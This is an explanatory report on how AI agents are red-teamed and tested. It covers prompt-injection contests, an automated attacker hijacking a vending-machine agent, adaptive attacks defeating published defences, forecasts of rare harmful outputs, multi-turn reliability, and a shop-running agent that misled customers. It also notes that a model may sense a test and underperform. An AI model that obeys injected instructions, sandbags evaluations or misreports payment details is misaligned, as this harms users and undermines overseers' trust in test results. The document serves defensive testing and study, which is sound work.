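Suppose a travel firm wants to test an agent that reads customers' emails and changes their bookings. The firm and its red team first agree on which version of the agent to attack, which safeguards stay on, and which threat model applies. They use invented customers and an isolated copy of the booking system, since some tests of AI agents have reached real companies' systems.

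Testers also define in advance what counts as a successful attack, such as the agent sending one customer's itinerary to someone else. A program should check for this in the system's records, because the agent's reply to the user may look normal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which most attacks counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it.

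During the attack, the red team records every attempt, including the failures, because otherwise nobody can tell whether ten successes took 20 attempts or 20,000.

The firm then fixes what the red team found. If the agent followed an instruction to send an itinerary to a stranger, the firm could train it to ignore such instructions, or the firm could block all messages to addresses that aren't on the booking. The block is usually the better fix because it works even when the agent is fooled.

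In a retest, the red team repeats the old attacks, tries to find new ones that get around the fix, and runs ordinary bookings to check that the agent still does its job. The ordinary bookings are needed because an agent that refused every email would pass the other two tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a test on an AI agent that managed a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. It practised on a simulated copy of the agent, then attacked the real one and met all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, made the agent order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. New safeguards were still being tested when OpenAI published the case, so the results don't include a retest.

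### Experts, automated search and public contests

Experts can understand what a system is for and invent new attacks, but they are slow and expensive. A program can try thousands of attacks overnight. Whether experts or programs find more depends heavily on the program, and may also have changed within a year.

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search for attacks with more than 500 participants in an online contest. On a selected set of cases, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. In July 2026, however, OpenAI reported that its automated red-teamer, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, on its copy of the arena that Dziemian and colleagues had used. OpenAI had trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this kind, which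 few other testers could afford. OpenAI did not state in its announcement how many attempts each side made, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

Automated search also tends to find the same attacks repeatedly. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Sweden. They ran two attack programs against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks, then retrained the model on the successful attacks from each program.

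| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Hijacked after retraining, worst of three new attacks | 19 of 40 tasks | 11 of 40 tasks |

PISmith found far more attacks, but the model retrained on them was easier to hijack. The researchers think many of its attacks were the same trick in different words, so the model learned to resist only a few tricks. A difference of eight tasks is weak evidence by itself, but the larger set of attacks also produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups they tried. A vendor's claim that its agent was tested against thousands of successful attacks therefore means little unless the vendor also reports how many different kinds there were.

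Public contests and bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for each weakness they report, bring in people whom a company would never have thought to hire. The contest run by Dziemian and colleagues offered $40,000 in prizes and drew 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about $4.60 in prize money per successful attack. Four of the five families of attack that worked most widely each came from a single participant, so a contest's result can depend on whether a few very skilled people enter. Someone with a valuable attack may also earn more by using it than by reporting it.

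A contest that nobody wins is also hard to interpret. After 6,000 attempts failed in one public challenge, Willison (2026) warned that this did not guarantee a more sophisticated attack would fail. Even if future attackers were no better than the earlier ones, their success rate could be as high as one in 2,000, the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three.

### Why the number of attempts matters

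An attacker needs to succeed only once, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 100 attempts, about 63% in 1,000, and about 95% in 3,000. If an automated attempt costs one cent, 1,000 attempts cost $10.

Real attempts are not independent, so the risk usually grows more slowly than this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan:

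| Attempts | Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 that succeeded | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

This is probably because repeated attempts soon succeed in situations where the model is weak and keep failing where it is strong. That is somewhat reassuring for a defender, but an attacker who can choose the situation will choose one where the model is weak.

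In Anthropic's computer-use test of Claude Opus 5, an attack program made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. When the model used extended thinking, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. An attacker who picked scenarios at random would therefore succeed 0.54% of the time on average. In the one vulnerable scenario, the success rate was about 7.5%, so 20 independent attempts there would have about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once.

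Attackers can also adjust their approach during a conversation. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations. The attack success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single messages to 24.7% in conversations, and against Gemini 3 Pro from 18.1% to 73.3%. For Amazon's Nova Micro, it fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. The ranking of the models also changed, so a buyer can't use the single-message results to predict which model will best resist attacks in longer conversations.

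Defenders can limit the number of attempts by watching for them. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of alerting staff, who then block the attacker. The attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding before being caught, given by p / (p + d), where p is the chance of success and d the chance of detection on each attempt. Without detection, a patient attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. Detection helps much less if the attacker can open new accounts or practise on a private copy, as GPT-Red did with the vending machine.

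### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

A developer may test 1,000 prompts before release and see no dangerous answer, but users will send millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate the risk across those millions of prompts from the smaller test.

Sending a prompt once shows only whether the model gave a dangerous answer that time. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability p that the prompt produces a dangerous answer, either from the model's output probabilities or by sending the prompt many times. A prompt with p = 0.001 almost always looks safe when tested once, but researchers can still compare its p with that of other prompts.

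The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics with which engineers estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Let p(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the p of the most dangerous prompt among n. For large n, the method assumes that

−ln p(n) = K × n^(−B),

where K and B are constants. Jones and colleagues fit them to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. Suppose the fitted curve gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 for the worst of 100 prompts and 1 in 1,000 for the worst of 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, and the forecast is that it falls by another quarter with every further tenfold increase.

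| Number of prompts | −ln p(n) | Probability that the worst prompt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 1 in 49 |

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, then compared the forecast with the true value. They did this for four Claude models from 2024 or earlier.

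The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the whole sample. This is an advantage because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact dangerous sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word that would make them useful. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

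The method also assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt to the model. It therefore suits a developer who wants to know what millions of ordinary users might trigger by chance or through simple misuse. It gives little protection against an expert who studies the model and writes a kind of prompt the test didn't include.

### Why fixed attack sets overstate security

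Many developers test a defence with a published list of attacks. Running the list takes little effort and lets them compare models, but the defence may have been designed or trained with those attacks in mind. A real attacker sees the defence first and then looks for a way around it.

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence. Their programs proposed an attack, scored the result, and used the score to improve the next attempt. Developers of most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

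| How the defence works | Example | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks which text the model should trust | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters suspicious text with another model | PIGuard | 71% |

A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. A buyer who saw only those figures would have thought both defences nearly perfect.

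Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and chose the attack most likely to beat each defence. They tested whether a defence could be broken and did not measure the resources this would take. Their results therefore don't show that a casual attacker would succeed 95% of the time, and the researchers accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attacks. For an agent that can move large sums of money, however, the main concern is a determined attacker.

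Fixed sets of attacks also become too easy as models improve. Anthropic dropped one prompt-injection benchmark in 2026 because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The most useful replacements are attacks that beat the strongest model. In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, while no attack that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

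### Prompt-injection results in 2026

Dziemian and colleagues found that all 13 models in their contest could be hijacked. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 was hijacked at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks kept succeeding at a roughly steady rate throughout the contest, so the participants had not run out of ideas.

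They describe these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because the participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the bound applies only to attackers of similar skill. GPT-Red can break GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of the same arena, so a better attacker can exceed the contest's rates.

Newer models do much better in their developers' own tests. Anthropic reports these success rates for attacks on two of its models with extended thinking:

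| Setting | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with extra safeguards | Scenarios broken, Opus 5 with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Using a computer's screen and mouse | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The improvement from one model to the next is too large and too consistent to be luck, but some of the low figures may still be too favourable. In the coding test, the attack program had learned from attacking models earlier than Opus 5, so it was only partly adapted to its target. Zero failures in 129 browsing scenarios is compatible with a failure rate of about 2% in similar scenarios. The results may also overstate the risk in one respect, because the attackers got up to 200 attempts at each scenario, and a real attacker who tried that often would be more likely to be noticed.

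Results in one setting don't carry over to another. Claude Mythos 5 let through 0.45% of attacks when writing code but 29.7% when browsing without extra safeguards. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in one coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a graphical screen with extended thinking, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

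Comparisons between companies are less certain. Anthropic ran 1,130 attacks from a later round of the Gray Swan contest on its own and other companies' models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and it used a fixed set of attacks.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red's attacks and reports that it fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. In Anthropic's test, however, GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than its predecessor GPT-5.5, at 20.0% against 20.8%. These results can be compatible because direct injections arrive through the conversation itself, while Anthropic's test hid them in outside material. A model also usually learns most about the attacker it trained with.

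TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes the same gap between direct and indirect attacks in OpenAI's own results. The gap seems to have continued with the next model, GPT-6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says OpenAI reported scores of 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. If both scores are the share of attacks resisted, indirect attacks succeed almost 300 times as often, and an agent that reads 1,000 hostile emails would obey about 29 of them.

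Defences can also fail by stopping the agent from working. PIPETTE, a system built in the study that compared PISmith and RL-Hammer, rewards an attack program for finding new kinds of attack and then trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against agents trained this way, while attackers who kept revising their attacks for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks chosen because they were easy to attack. Under one attack, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks, which would suit an attacker who wants to disrupt a business.

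Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, concludes that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A firm using agents therefore needs to limit what a hijacked agent can do, for example by requiring a person to approve large payments.

### Testing dangerous capabilities with safeguards off

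Attackers can use prompt injection to turn an agent against its user, but in misuse the user is the attacker. A more capable model can do more harm when misused, so testers look for the model's best performance to find the worst case for other people.

For an August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested for harmful answers at the lowest reasoning settings, since these cover most use, and for dangerous capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, to get an upper bound. The first test is closer to typical use than to a worst case. More reasoning can make a model easier to attack. In Anthropic's browsing test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 17.8% of the time without extended thinking and 31.5% with it.

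A normal model refuses many of the tasks in a capability test, so testers often use a "helpful-only" version that has had less training to refuse. Anthropic used one to measure how well Opus 5 could run two online influence campaigns, one to discourage people from voting and one to inflame divisions within a country. The helpful-only version scored 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32, while the normal version refused both tasks.

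These scores are medians of eight attempts at the hardest level. An upper bound would be closer to the best of the eight, because someone planning a campaign can discard the failures. A low score can also result from poor tools, or from a model that detects that it is being tested and performs below its ability.

Critics can object that such tests exaggerate the practical risk. The public can't use the helpful-only model, and a real campaign needs accounts, money and people as well as text. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 would need substantial human direction for many steps of such a campaign. A score of 26 out of 32 doesn't measure how likely a campaign is to succeed.

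Developers need the score to decide how strong the safeguards should be. If they tested only the normal model, they could not tell whether it was refusing a task or unable to do it, and they might conclude that it needs no safeguards. OpenAI treats the GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and fitted its safeguards to each model's capabilities. Safeguards also fail, as the adaptive attacks on published defences show, and someone who stole a copy of a model could remove many of them.

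Estimating the practical risk requires a second test, in which attackers try to get past the normal model's safeguards. Suppose a model can give expert help with a dangerous task, and its safeguards stop 99.9% of independent attempts. Someone who can make 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting that help at least once. If the model can't do the task, the same person gets nothing useful even when every safeguard fails.

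## How do systems cope with unclear, mistaken and changing human input?

A customer who wants to cancel one of her two flights may write "cancel my flihgt pls" without saying which one, and then decide to keep both. She isn't attacking the airline's agent and would happily answer a question, but her messages can still lead it to cancel a flight she wants.

### Forms of messy input

| Input | Example | What the system should do |
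|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "How much have I got left?" for "What is my balance?" | Give the same answer |
| Spelling error | "flihgt to Bostn fri" | Give the same answer |
| Missing fact | "Cancel my flight", from someone with two bookings | Ask which one |
| Contradiction | "Saturday the 14th", when the 14th is a Sunday | Ask which is right |
| Change of mind | "Make it Tuesday instead" | Change the day and keep the rest |
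| Gesture | A police officer holds up a hand at a green light | Stop until the officer signals again |

Paraphrases and spelling errors are the easiest to test because they don't change the correct result, so the tester can reuse the old answer key. Missing facts are harder to test because an agent that sensibly asks a question and waits may get no credit if the key accepts only a completed task.

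An agent also shouldn't ask about everything. Suppose it guesses correctly with probability p, a wrong guess costs L dollars, and a question takes time and patience worth c dollars to the customer. Asking is worthwhile when (1 − p) × L is greater than c. If the agent is 95% sure which flight she means and a wrong cancellation costs $300, guessing costs $15 on average, far more than c for a short question. If the worst outcome is a seat she likes slightly less, the agent should probably choose without asking. It needs a realistic estimate of p to decide well.

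Testers can reword existing tasks, have a language model play the user, or recruit people to use the system. Rewording isolates the effect of wording, but if every version has to keep the same meaning, it can't test how a system handles missing facts or changes of mind. A simulated user can reveal facts gradually and react to answers, though only in the ways its instructions and training allow. People make mistakes that nobody thought to script, but trials with them are slow, expensive and hard to repeat for every new model.

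### Rewording, new formats and faults

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared the effect of rewording with the effects of technical problems. The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and calculations, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The team excluded the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Each agent did every task five times under normal conditions, and then again under three kinds of change.

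| Ratio | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Prompt robustness | GPT-4o rewrote each task five ways, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments but no loss of information |
| Environment robustness | Data and tools had new names and formats, such as "2:00 PM" for "14:00:00" |
| Fault robustness | Tool calls met a timeout, server error or other fault with probability 0.2 |

Each ratio has the same form:

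robustness = min(accuracy after the change / accuracy under normal conditions, 1).

An agent that completes 80% of the original tasks and 60% of the reworded ones has a prompt robustness of 0.75. An agent that drops from 40% to 38% scores 0.95, although it completes far fewer reworded tasks, so a buyer needs to know the accuracy as well as the ratio. The ratio can also hide changes that cancel out. If rewording makes an agent fail five tasks it used to complete and complete five it used to fail, its robustness is still 1.

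Most models scored close to 1 under faults and changed formats, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so it can misread a request slightly and still choose the right one. On the open web, the same misreading can lead an agent to start a completely different search.

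The result for faults is weaker than the fault probability of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls has about a 19% chance of seeing any error. In the accompanying description, the agent makes the retries, so the actual test may have been harder. The study is good evidence that wording still matters, but weaker evidence that agents handle faults well.

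### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues also combined robustness, consistency and predictability into an overall reliability score. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

Low consistency held the score back. For a task with success rate p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome is the same every time. Agents often failed to repeat a success even at temperature zero, the least random setting. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

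Agents clearly improved in calibration and in following rules. A well-calibrated agent succeeds, for example, on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Recent models, especially Claude models, came closer to this, although overconfidence was still severe on the airline tasks. The newest models also broke rules much less often, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity before opening her account. The most common remaining violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

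On GAIA, however, newer models' confidence was no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but it can't use that confidence to decide when to ask a question.

The overall score probably understates the progress somewhat. Fault and environment robustness make up two ninths of the score and had little room to rise, because most models were already near the maximum. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of the score because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic violation.

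The paper also lists several limitations. The study tested one agent program on each of two benchmarks, and other programs might give different results. Language models judged the rule violations. The agents ran at a temperature of zero, which may make them look more reliable than they are in products that use a higher setting. The choice of measures is partly subjective, and the study excludes deliberate attacks. Every reworded task still contained all the information the agent needed, which real requests often lack.

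### When the facts arrive one at a time

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on requests that start out incomplete. It splits each of 600 complete instructions into short pieces. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will give three hours. The correct answer is five, because eight snowballs melt each hour, so he gains only 12 an hour.

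GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The 15 models tested ranged from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their tasks included writing Python programs, querying databases and summarising documents. Each model attempted every task ten times in each setting, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

Every model did worse on every kind of task when the facts arrived gradually, and models lost an average of 39% of their original scores. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on Python programs and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. Rewording the tasks to split them up can't account for most of the drop, because models kept 95.1% of their original scores when they received all the pieces as a list in one message.

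The loss came mainly from inconsistency. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a good run (the 90th percentile of scores) with a bad one (the 10th percentile). The good run's score fell by 16% on average, while the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points. Most models could still succeed, but the same request might get a correct answer in one run and a useless one in another.

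The transcripts suggest that performance fell because models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then stuck to their wrong answers when new facts arrived. They also gave too little weight to messages in the middle of the conversation. The performance of the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as that of the others. Setting the temperature to zero hardly helped, because one slightly different early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

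Repeating the user's earlier messages, either at every turn or once at the end, did help in tests of two models on four of the tasks.

| How the model receives the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| One at a time | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One at a time, repeating all earlier ones | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One at a time, with a full summary at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

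The final summary recovers about half of the loss, but a program can't easily supply one because the user could always send another message. A user can instead ask for a summary of her requests, correct it, and paste it into a new conversation.

### What has changed since 2025

Newer models still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an average loss of 33% in a 2026 follow-up by Laban's team on models from GPT-5 onward. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the new loss as relative to the single-message list, and the 2025 loss measured that way was about 36%.

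Training can reduce the loss considerably. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait until they had the facts and then answer as they would a complete request. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on split instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026), rewarding correct answers and justified refusals to answer raised performance from 62.6% to 75.1%. These gains come from tests much like the original one, so they don't show how the trained models would do with real users.

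Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that performance drops but dispute the explanation. They argue that the models are capable enough but misjudge what the user wants. The same models scored highly when they received all the information as a list in a single message, which supports this argument. The distinction matters little to customers, but it suggests that developers should work on when a model asks and when it waits, as the successful training methods did.

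*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering. It found that at least one did nearly as well when a question was split across several messages as when it came in a single message. Many others either searched badly when the question was split, or found the right evidence and failed to use it.

Results for the newest models come mostly from tests that can't isolate the effect of conversation. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. The researchers warn that the language model doing the grading couldn't see the results of earlier tool calls, so it may have marked some correct answers to follow-ups as wrong. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 points on the first question to 59.0 on the next, but follow-up questions may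 be harder. The 2025 experiment avoided this problem by giving models the same task in both settings.

### When users change their minds

In all of these split instructions, each new fact adds to the earlier ones, but when a user changes their mind, the system has to replace one fact and keep the others. If a customer moves her flight from Monday to Tuesday, a tester should check that the agent changed the day and kept her window seat and vegetarian meal.

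Programming is convenient for testing this because the tester can rerun the old checks after each new request. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models in eight-turn conversations on 542 tasks. Depending on the model, something that had worked earlier broke in 40 to 73% of tasks. Requests to handle errors or accept more kinds of input did the most damage, and later turns rarely repaired it. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o did best, but both are old, so the rates for current models could be quite different.

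The weak spots also differ between models. *FailureScope* (2026) identified a group of ten conversations, mostly involving revised instructions and references to much earlier messages. DeepSeek-v3.2 succeeded in all ten, while GPT and Claude models failed in about nine. The contrast is partly a result of the method, because the researchers grouped conversations by which models failed them. The ten also came from 363 conversations already chosen for difficulty, so they don't measure how often these models mishandle a change of mind in normal use.

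What an agent has to do also depends on when the customer changes her mind. If she says "actually, keep the flight" before the agent cancels it, the agent only has to stop, but if she says it afterwards, the agent has to find out whether the airline can restore the booking. A thorough test includes the same change of mind at both points. It could also have her change her mind twice, since an agent that tracks only her first and latest requests may handle a single change correctly by luck.

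### People using a chatbot for medical decisions

Testing a model with real people can produce a very different result from testing it alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems. The participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine.

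| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group on either measure. The models evidently had most of the medical knowledge, but the participants didn't benefit from it.

Both the participants and the models contributed to the failure. In the 30 conversations the researchers read, participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers (Nature Asia, 2026). A model tested alone receives the whole description, but a person using one has to decide which symptoms to mention, and may leave out a stiff neck if they don't know it can be a sign of meningitis. They also have to pick the right suggestion from the several the model offers.

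The participants were acting out written cases. Someone who is really ill might describe her symptoms more carefully, or be too frightened to describe them well. The models are at least two generations old, and a newer one may ask better questions. A higher exam score wouldn't show that it does, because these models already scored very well by themselves. This matters for public policy because health authorities are considering chatbots as a first point of contact for patients, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*.

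### Can simulated users replace people?

The strongest argument for simulated users is cost. Laban and colleagues estimate that their 200,000 simulated conversations cost about $5,000. Using people would have cost $400,000 at $2 per conversation. A developer can also repeat a simulated test after every change to a model and compare the results.

The Oxford trial is the best evidence against relying on simulated patients. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* notes that tests with them did not predict how badly people would do with the models. One likely reason is that a language model playing a patient has learned which symptoms matter to a doctor and tends to mention them. It also processes the whole of every answer, which a worried person may not read to the end.

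Laban and colleagues inspected several hundred simulated conversations and found errors by the simulated user or the automatic grading in fewer than 5%. This suggests that the simulator mostly followed its script, but it doesn't show that the script matches how people talk.

It's unclear whether simulated users make a test too easy or too hard. Laban and colleagues think their results understate the problem, because their simulated user eventually supplies every fact and never wanders off the subject. But it also never gives two facts in one message, which makes it more awkward than most people. To check whether this mattered, they split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even with two pieces, so the extreme splitting wasn't the cause. The average loss in real use also depends on how often people leave something out. If a quarter of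 requests are incomplete and scores on those fall by 24 points, the average falls by only six.

Simulated users are therefore good enough for finding failures and comparing two versions of a system, but not for estimating how many real users will succeed, especially where a mistake could injure someone. If an agent cancels the wrong flight in a plausible simulated conversation, the developer has found a defect, even if few customers would write those exact words.

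A small human trial can show whether a simulator is badly wrong. With 100 people, the 95% margin of error on a success rate is at most about ten percentage points. That is too wide to choose between two similar models, but the 60-point gap in the Oxford trial would have been obvious. The tester can then change the simulated user to make the mistakes that people made, and check it against a new group of people.

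### A police officer directing traffic

Driverless cars also have to remember an instruction after the person who gave it disappears from view. On November 19, 2026, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, because they could mishandle intersections where a person directs traffic.

The recall followed a collision on May 8, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes based on the filing. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an officer's command while the officer was hidden, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper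 Tiền Phong.

A test of gesture recognition would have missed this defect, because the car understood the signal correctly. The test has to continue after the car stops. On a closed track, an actor playing a traffic officer could stop the car. The tester could then have a lorry block the car's view of the officer for two, ten or thirty seconds, and check that the car stays put until the officer waves it on. Other runs could add a green light that contradicts the officer, or a bystander who waves at a friend. Actors who know the purpose of the test may signal too clearly, just as simulated customers explain themselves too well, so the tester should also use real traffic officers, signalling as they normally do.

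Waymo linked only this one collision to the defect, but that doesn't show how often cars moved without permission and hit nothing, which would be a better measure of the risk. The company began updating its cars in mid-September, about four months after the crash. It finished on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

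Police can signal with a car as well as with gestures. In California, they sometimes slow a whole freeway by weaving a patrol car across every lane with its lights on. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan reports that one Waymo tried to drive past such a roadblock. When he first encountered the manoeuvre, he didn't know what it meant, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. A useful test would include signals new to the software and give credit for a cautious response even when the car can't identify the signal.

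Caution causes problems here too. A car that discards an officer's stop command after ten seconds may move while a long lorry still hides the officer, but one that keeps the command indefinitely may block the lane after the officer has left. The car could request help from remote staff, but officers often direct traffic because the signals have failed, which is when those staff are busiest.

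## Which testing programmes combine these conditions, and which rules require them?

In a blackout, a driverless car may face dark traffic signals, an officer's gestures and slow answers from remote staff, all within a few minutes. Most published tests cover one such difficulty at a time. The four programmes described here each combine several, but none covers them all, and the law seldom requires tests to combine them.

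### Project Vend, a shop run by an AI agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, runs small shops for real customers. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built the system and stocked the shelves.

In the first phase, in early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a fridge, some baskets and an iPad checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The trial lasted a month, according to The Decoder. The agent could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers. Under the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, it had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

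The agent lost money. Customers talked it into discount codes and free goods, and the steepest fall in its net worth came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and it passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online. When an employee asked why it gave staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were staff, the agent announced an end to discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

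When the same customers asked how to make harmful substances, the agent refused. Its training against dangerous requests evidently carried over to the shop, but it gave in easily to a friendly colleague who wanted a lower price. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree.

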